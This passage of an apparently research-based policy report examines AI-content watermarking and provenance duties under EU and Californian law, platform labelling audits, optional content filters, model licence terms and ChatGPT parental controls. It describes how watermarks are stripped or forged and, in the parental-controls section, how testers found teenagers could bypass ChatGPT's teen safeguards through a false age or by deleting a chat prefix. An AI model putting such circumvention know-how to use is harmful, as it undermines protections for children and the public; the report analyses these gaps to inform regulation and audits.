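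A provider of AI images could try the same defence. Every known watermark fails against some kind of editing, so the provider could blame each lost mark on the limits of technology. The regulator would then have to show that a better mark was possible.

The usual reply is that the duty becomes stricter as technology improves. Suppose the best available watermark survives ordinary sharing 60% of the time today and 90% in three years. A law requiring 60% would soon be too easy to meet, and one requiring 100% would put every provider in breach immediately. A law requiring the best feasible watermark would raise its standard from 60% to 90% without an amendment. The European Commission takes this view and expects providers to keep adapting their methods as the state of the art changes.

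But the standard rises only when the industry accepts that a better method works. In the guidelines, the "state of the art" means what people in the field accept as good practice, which doesn't necessarily include the latest research. If a laboratory invented a much tougher watermark, companies might not have to use it for some time. The large AI companies also have a reason to be slow to prove that a better mark is feasible, because doing so may raise their own costs. Firms that sell marking tools have the opposite incentive, and they can sign the Code and join the groups that will discuss its technical progress.

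Article 50(2) still has protections that the data-transfer rule seems to have lacked. Under the guidelines, feasibility is objective, so a provider can't plead that its own engineers are too few or too inexperienced. A method's cost can count, but it is weighed against the benefit to the public, not against what a particular company can afford. The Code also gives regulators a benchmark. If more than 100 organisations have committed to two layers of marking, a rival will struggle to argue that two layers are impossible.

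A provider that hasn't signed the Code should be ready to compare its methods with those in the Code and explain the differences. Regulators may also ask it for more information than they ask of signatories.

On balance, the qualifier "feasible" doesn't make the EU's duty meaningless, but it makes the duty depend heavily on the Code. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, which is a long time in this field. If the reviews are late or change too little, "feasible" will come to mean whatever was normal in June 2026. California's qualifier is wider, so the argument that it creates a loophole is stronger.

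### Privacy, disability and free expression

A mark that records too much could expose the person who made an AI image, such as a dissident mocking a minister. Under the guidelines, marks concern how the content was made, not who made it. Providers should not process information about the creator for marking or detection, and they should delete any other personal data after detection. Signatories to the Code should likewise leave private details out of the fuller metadata it encourages, unless the details are strictly necessary or the user asks for them.

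These rules deal with the most obvious danger, but the Code's signed metadata still includes the time of signing where the system knows it. Someone with access to the provider's logs could compare that time with users' requests and perhaps identify the account. A provider could reduce this risk by recording only the date or by deleting its logs quickly.

Checking whether AI made a picture can also be a privacy problem. A woman who finds what may be a fake nude of herself might want to check it without uploading it to a technology company. The Commission prefers detectors that run on the user's own device, which would make the upload unnecessary. But for watermarks, providers can for now rely on tools that run on their own servers.

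Disability Rights California's objection to marking assistive AI voices also applies in Europe. The EU guidelines exempt content that "only transforms authentic human input through assistive technologies", including custom synthetic voices, because the software changes the sound of the message but not its meaning. Unlike California's temporary exemption, the EU's has no end date.

The same voice-cloning program can serve a person with ALS and a fraudster who imitates somebody's daughter on the phone. The guidelines require marks on realistic speech in a specific person's voice unless the use is assistive, so a provider that serves both groups has to tell them apart. It could offer a separate product for assistive use, but asking customers to prove a disability would create another privacy problem.

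Another objection, that the law makes people attach a statement to their own work, seems weak for hidden marks, because the provider adds the mark, viewers don't see it, and it indicates only that AI was involved. Visible labels intrude more, and the Act makes more allowances for them. Private individuals don't have to use them. DLA Piper explains that a deepfake in an evidently artistic or satirical work can be disclosed in places such as the end credits, where the notice won't spoil the work. AI-written text on public matters needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

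The greater risk to expression comes from how platforms use the marks. A platform could show marked pictures to fewer people, which would hurt a satirist who uses AI openly but not a propagandist who strips the mark. According to the guidelines, a mark should not affect decisions about whether content is illegal, but that principle doesn't cover how a platform ranks lawful content.

False alarms could also harm honest photographers. At the rate that Gowal and colleagues used, one in a thousand, a platform that scanned a million genuine photographs would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them as AI-generated. A false flag on a holiday picture is an annoyance, but on a photograph of a war crime it could destroy the evidence's credibility. A stricter detection threshold would produce fewer such errors but miss more marked images that someone has edited.

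## How provenance marks are lost, and how many survive

The EU and California both require a picture to carry a mark when it leaves the generator, but whether that mark reaches a viewer depends on what people and software do to the file afterwards. Recent tests suggest that signed records rarely survive the first social platform they are uploaded to, while good watermarks usually do. Platforms also often fail to label files that arrive with their marks intact.

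### What ordinary handling does

A picture can carry a signed record, a watermark, or a metadata tag, which is an unsigned note in the file labeling the picture as made by software.

A file can lose its provenance mark as soon as someone saves it. Videos from OpenAI's Sora app normally carry a signed record, but The Decoder, a technology news site, got a clip without one by right-clicking and choosing "Save as".

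If the user then crops the picture, the pixels no longer match the hash in the signed record, so the signature check fails. Editing software that supports the standard can add a new signed entry describing the crop, which keeps the history intact. Other software leaves a broken record or none. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, therefore calls signed records tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. A plain tag has no hash, so it may survive the crop, but anyone can change or delete it.

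Converting a file to another format often drops both kinds of metadata, because the software writes a new file and may copy only the picture. A screenshot always drops them, since it captures only what is on the screen.

A watermark is in the pixels, so it usually survives all of this. It fails when too little of the pattern remains, for example after a severe crop or several rounds of heavy compression. AI editing tools are a harder test because they may redraw the whole picture when the user wanted to change only the sky. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends stress-testing any mark in the pixels with such edits. Adding more watermarks only partly helps, since Young and colleagues warn that detection errors increase when too many tools mark the same picture.

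| Handling | Signed record | Plain tag | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from a web page | May be missing from the copy | May be missing from the copy | Stays |
| Cropping | No longer matches, unless the editor signs a new entry | Often stays | Usually readable, unless little of the picture remains |
| Format conversion | Often disappears | Often disappears | Usually readable |
| Upload and compression | Usually disappears | Usually disappears | Usually readable, though heavy compression can destroy it |
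| Screenshot | Disappears | Disappears | Usually readable |
| Editing with an AI tool | No longer matches, unless the tool signs a new entry | Often disappears | May disappear |

### Accident, choice and deliberate removal

The same loss can have different legal consequences depending on who caused it and why. A customer who takes a screenshot to send to a friend probably doesn't know that the picture had a provenance record. A platform that deletes metadata from every upload has chosen to do so, even if it isn't trying to hide where any particular picture came from.

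Platforms delete metadata partly to save space. According to Fritz, a signed record often takes more than 10 kilobytes and is sometimes larger than the picture. But a billion records of 10 kilobytes each would fill only 10 terabytes, which is very little for a company that already stores the billion pictures. Privacy is a better reason, because a photograph's metadata can reveal where someone lives. Still, a platform could delete the location and keep the information about AI.

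A platform that compresses a file has to keep the old record and also sign a new entry describing what it did, because compression changes the pixels so that they no longer match the old record. TikTok already does something similar when it attaches a signed record of its own AI labels to files that people download.

Deliberately removing metadata takes almost no skill. To remove a watermark, someone has to disturb its pattern without visibly spoiling the picture, or use another AI model to make a near-copy. Fritz finds it hard to imagine a watermark that could fully survive such copying. A good watermark still makes removal more trouble, which may be enough to stop people who don't care much about removing it.

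A ban on removing watermarks is hard to enforce because a successful removal leaves no obvious trace, so an investigator needs other evidence that the picture ever had one.

### Finding a lost record

A checker can use a watermark to recover a record that the file has lost. When the generator makes a picture, the provider stores the full signed record in an online database under a reference number, and the watermark carries that number. If a platform later deletes the metadata, a checker can read the number from the pixels, fetch the record and compare the picture with the original described there.

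This repairs the damage from most uploads and screenshots. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a research review, argues that watermarks and signed records work best when they connect this way, rather than repeating the same claim.

The recovered record describes the picture as it was when someone last signed it, so it can't show later edits made without signing software. The provider also has to keep the database online for as long as the picture circulates, which could be decades. And whoever runs the database can see which pictures people are checking, a privacy problem that Fritz raises about any record stored apart from its file.

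### How many generators mark their images

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content*, tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU and Californian duties began. They chose the systems from search results, Apple's app store and Hugging Face's lists of popular models and apps. They made at least two pictures with each, including one of a PhD student and one obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata, ran the available watermark detectors and read the providers' documentation.

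| Type of system | Tested | Some form of hidden mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company running its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App that says it uses another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Open model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App that doesn't say whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) |

The 38% figure overstates how common marking is, because five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images. Eleven of the 19 relied on metadata, seven on a watermark, and Google's Gemini used both. However, the researchers could have missed a watermark that a provider neither documented nor offered a detector for.

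Marks often failed to pass from a model's developer to the apps built on it. Many apps that used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs produced output with no detectable watermark, even though both companies supply marking software.

Large providers have done more since then, but their business customers often have to switch marking on. On 2 December 2026, the day the EU's grace period ended, the French AI company Mistral announced a watermark and signed metadata. Marking is on by default in Mistral's own app, Vibe, while developers who use its models in their own products can opt in, according to its *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*. OpenAI also made its text watermark opt-in for developers, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). Under the EU's rules, a company that offers its own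 app is usually responsible for ensuring that the output is marked, so a customer that overlooks this setting could be in breach.

### What platforms keep and show

Four tests between October 2025 and September 2026 measured what social platforms do with AI content. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) used one Sora video, after confirming that it carried a signed record. Indicator made hundreds of posts in its first audit and repeated it five months later. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the only one of the four tests run after the new laws began to apply.

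| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | None kept the record; only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 labelled (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
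| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, 59 uploads to four platforms | 36 labelled (61%): Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

Labelling seems to be improving, but the tests used different files and platforms, so the trend is uncertain. The apparent rise in Instagram's labelling rate from 14% to 82% may partly reflect the choice of generators. In March, Indicator found that Meta wasn't adding signed records to images from its own Meta AI. The result also depended on which device uploaded the file.

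For the September test, the researchers asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. They checked each file for marks, posted it from an empty account and looked for a label 24 hours later. Of the 17 files, 15 carried machine-readable marks. The other two, from the company Luma, had only a visible logo. Excluding the Luma files, platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%.

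Platforms failed to label about a third of the uploads that had a readable mark. TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's files, although each carried a signed record and a watermark. YouTube did not label OpenAI's video, but six months earlier it had labelled all the OpenAI content in Indicator's test.

The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the metadata was gone, but OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still detect their own marks. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because only five of the original files had Google's SynthID watermark.

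A platform can read a mark when a picture is uploaded, show a label and then delete the mark. The label helps the platform's own users, but anyone who downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere may pass on a file with no metadata. The label may also be easy to miss. In a larger sample of posts, viewers could see only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's without opening the description.

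For that sample, the researchers collected 10,722 posts in late August 2026, using search terms such as "flood", "war" and "deepfake". Three researchers examined 500 posts by hand. Among the 400 found with terms about politics, security and similar subjects, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had one of the platform's AI labels. The people who posted the pictures probably added some of these labels themselves. On Instagram and TikTok, posters had added about 40% of all AI labels.

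### How well deployed watermarks work

In Google's own tests of SynthID, Gowal and colleagues compared a version offered to partners with several published methods and found it the hardest to see and the most reliable after common edits. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI security research, puts the robustness of Google's image watermark to such edits at over 99%. Fritz was more cautious, because Google had released too little detail for outsiders to assess the method properly. The September upload test gives Google's results some independent support, though nobody in it tried to remove the mark.

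Text is much harder to mark because a sentence offers fewer places to hide a pattern. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, catches about 80% of AI-written passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches only 17%. A student could easily change that many words while tidying up an essay, without trying to evade detection.

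The public also needs a way to check for provenance marks. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that former OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson welcomed the EU law but was disappointed that the public lacked effective detection tools for text.

### Marks in open-weight image generators

Pictures from an open-weight model can lack a mark because nobody installed the separate program that adds it. A developer who loads the weights into different software still gets good pictures and sees no error message about the missing mark. In the 2025 study, Rijsbosch and colleagues tried five popular open models through Hugging Face's own web interface and found no marks in any of the pictures.

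Training the mark into the weights avoids this problem. Fritz describes a method called Stable Signature. The developer first trains a program to read a hidden message from a picture. The developer then fine-tunes the model's decoder, which turns the model's internal representation into pixels, until every picture it makes contains the same message. The model then makes marked pictures in any software, because there is no separate marking program to leave out.

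The survey of AI security research reports that a mark can still be detected more than 90% of the time after someone crops away 90% of the picture. But Fritz notes that methods of this kind often reduce image quality and work less well when another AI model regenerates the picture.

Cropping tests only whether a mark survives changes to the picture, but users of an open-weight model can also change the model. Someone who fine-tunes it to draw in a new style usually leaves the decoder alone, so a mark trained into the decoder would probably last. Someone who retrains the decoder, or replaces it with an unmarked one, could remove the mark, whether or not they meant to. Before requiring trained-in marks, a regulator would most need to know how often they survive further training, but good figures are hard to find.

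Deliberate removal is also easier when the attacker has the model. According to the same survey, no watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full access to the system. The developer can't change the mark in copies people have already downloaded. Trained-in marks therefore seem most useful against neglect, which may well explain most of the unmarked apps in the 2025 study.

### Measured values in the formula

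The share of AI images that reach a viewer with a readable mark is C = e × u × s × r. The published tests measure these factors in pairs. A test of generators on their ordinary settings measures e × u, the share of images that leave the system with a mark. An upload test measures s × r, the share of marks that survive and are read, for fresh files that go straight to a platform.

| Factors | Measured value | Basis | Main weakness |
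|---|---|---|---|
| e × u, low | 0.38 | 19 of 50 systems, 2025 | Counts a tiny app the same as ChatGPT, and predates the laws |
| e × u, high | 0.88 | 15 of 17 files, September 2026 | Covers only ten popular tools |
| s × r | 0.65 | 34 of 52 uploads of marked files, September 2026 | Leaves out earlier handling, and counts labels that viewers may have to click to see |

With the low value for e × u, C = 0.38 × 0.65, or about 25%. With the high value, it is about 57%. The 33% of deepfakes that carried labels falls between the two, but this only weakly confirms the estimate. Some of those labels came from users rather than marks, and YouTube also has a detection system that doesn't need a mark. With only 43 deepfakes, the true share could plausibly be from about 20% to nearly 50%.

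There are no good data for u alone, because providers don't say how many business customers switch marking on. There are none for s alone either, because nobody seems to have measured how many AI pictures pass through a screenshot, a messaging app or an editor before reaching a public platform. A proper estimate of e would also have to count images rather than systems.

Platforms could probably improve the total with the least effort. If all four had labelled every marked file in the September test, s × r would have risen from 0.65 to 1 and C from about 57% to 88%. They would not need a new kind of watermark, because the researchers found the marks with free tools. Platforms already process each upload, and some read marks that others miss. Instagram labelled 14 of the 17 files, while X labelled 7 of the same 17.

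For small apps, however, the bigger problem is that the pictures have no mark to begin with. Of the 40 systems outside the group of companies that run their own models, only 11 had one in 2025. Asking thousands of app makers to build their own marking would be slow and expensive. A few model developers could do more by turning marking on by default for business customers, especially since most of the apps and open models that named their source relied on a handful of developers.

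Neither change would do much about deceivers, who can simply choose an unmarked generator.

### Forged marks

Someone can also add a false mark. The simplest forgery is to tag a real photograph as "AI-generated" to discredit it, as Fritz points out. A government embarrassed by a picture of police violence could spread a tagged copy and then cite the tag as evidence that the picture is fake.

A signature makes such a forgery easier to trace, but the software signs any claim the signer makes. Young and colleagues also describe an attacker who strips the original record, alters the picture and signs a new record. A careful checker would notice an unfamiliar signer, but an ordinary viewer may see only a reassuring icon, which forgers can also paste onto the picture.

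The guarantee against tampering also has gaps. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) explains that the C2PA standard lets a file exclude some of its contents from the check, so a change to the excluded part can go unnoticed. According to Fritz, the standard also accepts signatures whose certificates have expired or been revoked. A certificate is supposed to show that the signer is still trustworthy.

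An attacker can undermine the recovery of lost records by copying the watermark from one picture to another. The detector then finds a valid reference number but fetches the wrong record. Comparing the picture with the original described in the record should expose the mismatch, but a platform that shows labels automatically may skip that step.

Making a watermark tolerate more edits can make forgery worse, because the mark stays readable after someone has changed what the picture shows, and the changed version may then seem authentic. Fritz suggests using a strict mark for verification and a more tolerant one for general detection.

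Forgery matters more as marks become more common, because people will rely on marks more. If a platform hides or demotes marked pictures, forgers could easily suppress real pictures by adding marks to them.

### Unmarked pictures

A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is real. Of the 400 posts about politics, security and similar subjects, 43 (11%) were deepfakes. If about 9% of those 400 posts had an AI label, as in the larger sample, then 364 had none, and 29 of these (8%) were deepfakes. So a missing label lowered the chance that a post was a deepfake only from 11% to 8%. The true figures are probably higher, since the researchers counted only fakes they could recognise.

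Finding no watermark in a text also doesn't show that a person wrote it, as Southern (2026) warns in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that a student used OpenAI's model and then changed a quarter of the words. With the detection rates Rijo reports, finding no watermark lowers that chance only to about 46%.

Partial labelling can do harm if viewers don't understand this. Some studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. Let a be the number of percentage points by which a label reduces belief that an AI picture is real, and b the number by which a missing label increases it. The average benefit across all AI pictures is

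C × a − (1 − C) × b

which is positive when C is greater than b / (a + b). As an invented example, if a is 20 and b is 5, labelling helps on average once it covers more than 20% of AI pictures. At 33% coverage, it reduces mistaken belief by about 3 points. But for deceivers who always avoid marks, C is zero, and labelling everyone else's pictures makes their fakes 5 points more believable.

Clearer wording could reduce b even if watermarks don't improve. A checking tool can display "origin unknown" instead of "no AI found", and platforms could explain that many AI pictures have no label.

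A more ambitious answer is to treat unmarked pictures as suspicious. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that signed metadata can deter removal only if its absence counts against a picture. Real photographs would then need records too, so cameras would have to sign their pictures and platforms would have to preserve those records. California's rule for camera makers begins only in 2028 and lets buyers turn the feature off. For many years after that, most genuine photographs would have no record, including every picture from an older phone and those from people who turned the feature off for their own safety.

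## Optional safety settings and licence terms in products built on AI models

Developers supply other safeguards that, like provenance marks, other people have to keep in place. App makers choose how strict a model's content filters are, people who adapt an open-weight model are supposed to pass on its licence terms, and parents can limit what a child's chatbot does. One argument for leaving these choices open is that most people keep the default settings, so a law only has to require safe defaults.

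### The argument from defaults

Suppose a content filter comes switched off, and a share a of customers turn it on. If the same filter came switched on, a share b would turn it off. The filter runs for a of the customers under the first default and for 1 − b under the second, so changing the default raises use by

1 − a − b

which is the share of customers who keep whatever they get. As an invented example, if 10% would turn the filter on and 5% would turn it off, use rises from 10% to 95%.

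People leave settings alone because they have never heard of them, because changing them is a nuisance, or because they take the default as advice. They therefore tend to keep whichever default the developer picks, but are less likely to if they have a motive to change it. A company that runs an erotic chatbot will look for a way to turn a safety setting off, much as people who want to deceive others will look for a way to turn off marking.

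### Content filters for app makers

Google and Microsoft both let app makers adjust the filters on the models they host, but they have moved their defaults in opposite directions.

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. In July 2024, Google blocked anything with a medium or high probability of being unsafe by default. By November 2025, it blocked nothing by default in most categories on its newer stable models. By mid-2026, the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models was "Off", according to Google's *Safety settings*. Google's *Safety and content filters* states that on its cloud platform, "Off" also means the app maker receives no metadata from the filter. The app therefore can't use Google's ratings to run its own filter.

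App makers cannot, however, disable Google's built-in protections in Gemini against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and the model's training may lead it to decline other requests.

On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the main filters block content of medium or high severity by default, according to *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. Any customer can change the threshold, for example to block only high-severity content, but needs approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. According to the February 2025 version of *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers. Customers still needed approval in 2026, according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum. Microsoft also has detectors for copyrighted text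 and code and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Microsoft's documentation listed these detectors as off by default in November 2024 and on by default three months later.

| Filter | Earlier default | Later default | Can the app maker turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, four adjustable categories | Blocks medium and high probability (July 2024) | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later (mid-2026) | Yes |
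| Google, severe harms | No earlier record compared | Always on (mid-2026) | No |
| Microsoft, main content filters | Blocks medium and high severity (May 2024) | Still on (2026) | Only with approval |
| Microsoft, jailbreaks and protected material | Off (November 2024) | On (February 2025) | Yes |

Google's adjustable filters would now satisfy a law that requires filters to be available, but not one that requires them to be on by default. Microsoft's main filters go further than the second law would require, because app makers need permission to turn them off. In both cases, the app maker makes the choice, and a teenager who uses a homework app built on Gemini probably can't tell whether the app maker turned the filters on.

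App makers can have good reasons to want weaker filters. According to the answer on Microsoft's forum, the defaults sometimes block legitimate text, especially text containing personal information. A hospital that summarises injury reports, or a company that reviews abusive posts, needs a model that can handle unpleasant material. When Google's filter blocks a request, the app gets an error message instead of an answer. This directly harms the app maker, whereas much of the benefit of filtering goes to other people.

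Google's change also shows that app makers can lose a safeguard by leaving their settings alone. Those who relied on the 2024 default lost the filters when they switched to a newer model, without deciding to remove them. If most app makers keep the default settings, many Gemini apps now run without these filters, including apps whose makers would have been happy to keep them.

### The Stable Diffusion filter

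When Stability AI and its partners released the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, the accompanying software included a "safety checker", a separate program that compared each finished picture with a fixed list of sexual concepts. The version on Hugging Face replaced close matches with a black image. The checker ran by default, but anyone with the model on their own computer could disable it with a small change to the code.

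The default therefore applied only to people who used the supplied software unmodified. Someone who loaded the weights into other software got the default its author had chosen. If that author had left out the checker, a user who never changed a setting had no filter. Users of an open-weight model tend to keep the defaults of whichever version they download, which may not be the original developer's.

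### Use restrictions in model licences

A developer who can't keep a filter in place can still publish the model's weights under a licence that lists forbidden uses. The licence also requires anyone who passes on the model, or an altered version of it, to pass on the same terms, which creates a preservation duty by contract. If everyone complies, each later user learns of the restrictions, and the developer can in principle take action against someone who breaks them.

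*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of Hugging Face, quotes the licence for Google's Gemma models. The licence requires people who share Gemma or a model derived from it to supply a copy of the agreement, and it forbids uses such as generating pornography. A researcher who fine-tunes Gemma and publishes the result under the MIT licence, which has no such restriction on use, breaks Google's terms. But a company that downloads the new version may never learn that those terms exist, and it's less clear whether they would then bind it.

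Laufer and colleagues examined 1.86 million models to see how often licences change. Among 320,065 pairs of a model and one derived from it, 15% had different licences. Most changes were from restrictive licences, such as those for Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to permissive licences, which allow almost any use, or copyleft licences, which require derived works to stay under similar terms. When a model derived from Gemma had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, both permissive.

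The 15% figure is a poor measure of how often people drop use restrictions. Some changes break no rule, such as a switch between two compatible permissive licences. More than 60% of the licences that models list are permissive and have no use restrictions to lose, so the rate for restrictive licences could be well above 15%. Losses can also build up over several generations. If each generation had an independent 15% chance of a licence change, about 61% of licences would be unchanged after three.

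Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, compared the licences of AI models with the licences in software projects that use them. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for projects that used any of 9,112 popular models. They checked that each project's code ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 projects that used 6,999 of the models.

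| Model's licence | What it requires | Share of links where the project kept the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Mainly credit to the author | 91.9% |
| Strong copyleft | Derived works stay under the same or compatible terms | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | No commercial use | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | A weaker form of copyleft | 1.7% |
| AI-specific | Often restricts uses and requires later users to receive the terms | 0.4% |

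Jewitt and colleagues flagged 35.5% of the 362,424 model-to-project links they could classify as licence conflicts. The result depends heavily on the rules they used. When they applied the European Union's licence-compatibility rules to model-to-project links, the rate was 3.2%, and with the rules from an earlier study it was 1.1%.

Most of the difference comes from AI-specific licences. Jewitt and colleagues treat these as requiring an application to include the model's original terms, even when the application's own code has another licence. Of the 128,568 conflicts they found, about 110,700 involve such licences. Without those conflicts, the rate would fall from 35.5% to about 5%.

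The audit's rule may be too strict for many projects. A project on GitHub often contains only code that fetches the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it. The user then gets the model from a page that displays its original licence, while the project's permissive licence covers the project's own code. It's hard to say that such a project has stripped the model's terms, although a user who never visits the page may not see them. The audit also examined only licences, so it doesn't show which projects obeyed the model's terms in practice.

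Still, a retention rate of 0.4% suggests that use restrictions rarely appear in the projects that use a model. Inertia alone could explain this, because including the terms takes an extra step that many programmers won't think of. Jewitt and colleagues found that 86.4% of the conflicts could be fixed if the project chose a compatible licence. They suggest that convenience and limited awareness explain much of the problem. Laufer and colleagues instead suspect that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Licence records don't show why someone chose a licence, so they can't be used to decide between these explanations.

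### Shorter documentation

Derived models also tend to come with less documentation. On Hugging Face, a model card is a page where a developer can describe a model's uses and risks or recommend a filter. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card is on average about half as long as the original's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derived models have cards that appear, from their wording, to have been generated by a program.

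A short card may still be adequate, since it may link to the original and the lost text may be unrelated to safety. But documentation matters more when the law relies on it. If a provider gives licensees California's required notice only in the model card, the notice could disappear as soon as someone publishes a derived model with a new card.

### Parental controls in chatbots

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, a parent invites a teenager to link accounts, and the controls apply once the teenager accepts. A teenager can also invite a parent. The parent can then set quiet hours, turn off voice mode or image generation, and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that the teenager can't change settings the parent manages. The Decoder reports that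 the parent is notified if someone removes the link.

Public figures on how many families use these controls are hard to find. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes the controls in detail but does not give the number of linked accounts. Surveys about related habits are only a rough guide.

The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) surveyed about 2,000 parents and 2,000 children in the United States and Australia. Among families with smartphone access, 49% had parental controls on the phone and 68% had at least one household rule about using it. The share with phone controls is far higher than the share of parents who ever used the V-chip, so families don't always ignore optional controls. But fewer families probably use ChatGPT's controls, because they cover one service and need the teenager's agreement, while phone controls can cover many apps at once.

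Many parents may not know that their child uses generative AI, and a parent who doesn't know won't send an invitation. In the same survey, 38% of children said they had used it in the past week, but only 27% of parents said their child had. Even if every parent who said yes was right, the parents of about 29% of these recent users didn't know about that use, though some may have known that their child used AI at other times.

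British parents seem to do little to manage AI use specifically. In a survey of 2,000 parents for UK Safer Internet Centre's *Smart tech, safe choices* (2026), 72% felt confident about discussing safe AI use with their child, but only 19% had set rules or guidelines for using AI at home. In a US survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media (2026), more than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about AI safety.

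Low use of parental controls doesn't necessarily mean that parents object to them. Internet Matters (2026), a British online safety organisation, found that 49% of parents wanted information about setting up controls. Among parents who had used its website, 41% said they had then set up controls on their child's devices, though these parents are probably more motivated than most. The organisation argues that parental consent should not replace safer defaults.

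### Automatic protections for teenagers

If OpenAI's system estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT automatically applies stronger safeguards, whether or not a parent has linked an account. In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, which includes a setting to reduce sensitive content. The setting is on by default, and the teenager can't turn it off.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay. But test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. A teenager may therefore be able to avoid the restrictions just by giving a false age when signing up. Teenagers could also bypass a parent's study hours by deleting the "@study" prefix from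 a new chat.

Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts linked to a parent, but received no parental alerts. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

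OpenAI promises alerts only in limited situations, and not all 450 prompts called for one, so sending only two alerts doesn't mean the system failed 448 times. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying. A parent with such an account would have found the controls, linked the accounts and left the alerts on, so neither inertia nor motive explains the failure. Under a law that measured only how many families had alerts switched on, these accounts would have counted as successes.

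### When a default is enough

These cases support a limited version of the argument from defaults. A default is most useful when the people who can change it have little reason to, and much weaker when they gain from removing the safeguard and the harm falls on someone else.

| Safeguard | What happens if nobody acts | Who has a motive to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Google's adjustable filters on newer models | No filtering | App makers who worry about harmful answers |
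| Microsoft's main filters | Filtering stays on | App makers whose work or business the filter obstructs |
| Use restrictions in a licence | Later users may not receive them | Developers who want the terms enforced |
| ChatGPT's parental controls | Accounts stay unlinked | Parents who know about the controls |
| ChatGPT's automatic teen protections | They apply if the system identifies a teenager | Teenagers who want the adult version |

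Where inertia is the main problem, a legislature could change the default or remove a step. For example, a site that hosts models could automatically copy the original licence to each derived model and ask uploaders for a reason before they change it. This would probably prevent many careless omissions, but it wouldn't stop someone who deliberately chose a different licence.

Where motive is the main problem, the provider needs some control over whether customers can turn off the filters. Microsoft's approval process lets it ask why a customer wants unfiltered output, and it can grant the hospital's request while refusing another company's. Microsoft also monitors for use that may break its terms. However, a small company with a legitimate need may wait a long time for approval or not qualify to apply. These controls are also of little use with open-weight models.

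### Counting the filters and controls that people keep

Documentation shows the default settings, but a regulator also needs to know which settings customers keep. Google and Microsoft could measure this for content filters, because their own systems apply the settings. They could publish the share of active apps, and of requests, that use each threshold. Google could also compare the share of apps with filtering before and after its default became "Off". A sharp fall would mean that most app makers had been keeping the filter through inertia, while little change would mean that they had been choosing it.

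An independent auditor could estimate the share of apps with filters on to within roughly five percentage points by checking a random sample of about 400. The auditor would need access to the apps' settings, because an outsider who gets no answer from an app often can't tell whether a filter blocked the request or the model refused it.

For parental controls, OpenAI could report how many parents sent an invitation, how many teenagers accepted, and how many accounts were still linked three months later. These figures would show whether families never start, fail to agree or give up. They would miss teenagers who registered as adults, so that group would need a separate estimate from a survey of families. Testers would also need to check that the alerts work.

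A licence audit could sample the projects that Jewitt and colleagues flagged and check whether each one distributes the model itself, whether its users see the restrictions, and whether the application does anything the licence forbids.

The audits should report results by type of product as well as overall, because the overall average could be high even if companion chatbots that teenagers use are unfiltered.

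## Whether refusals survive further training of open-weight models

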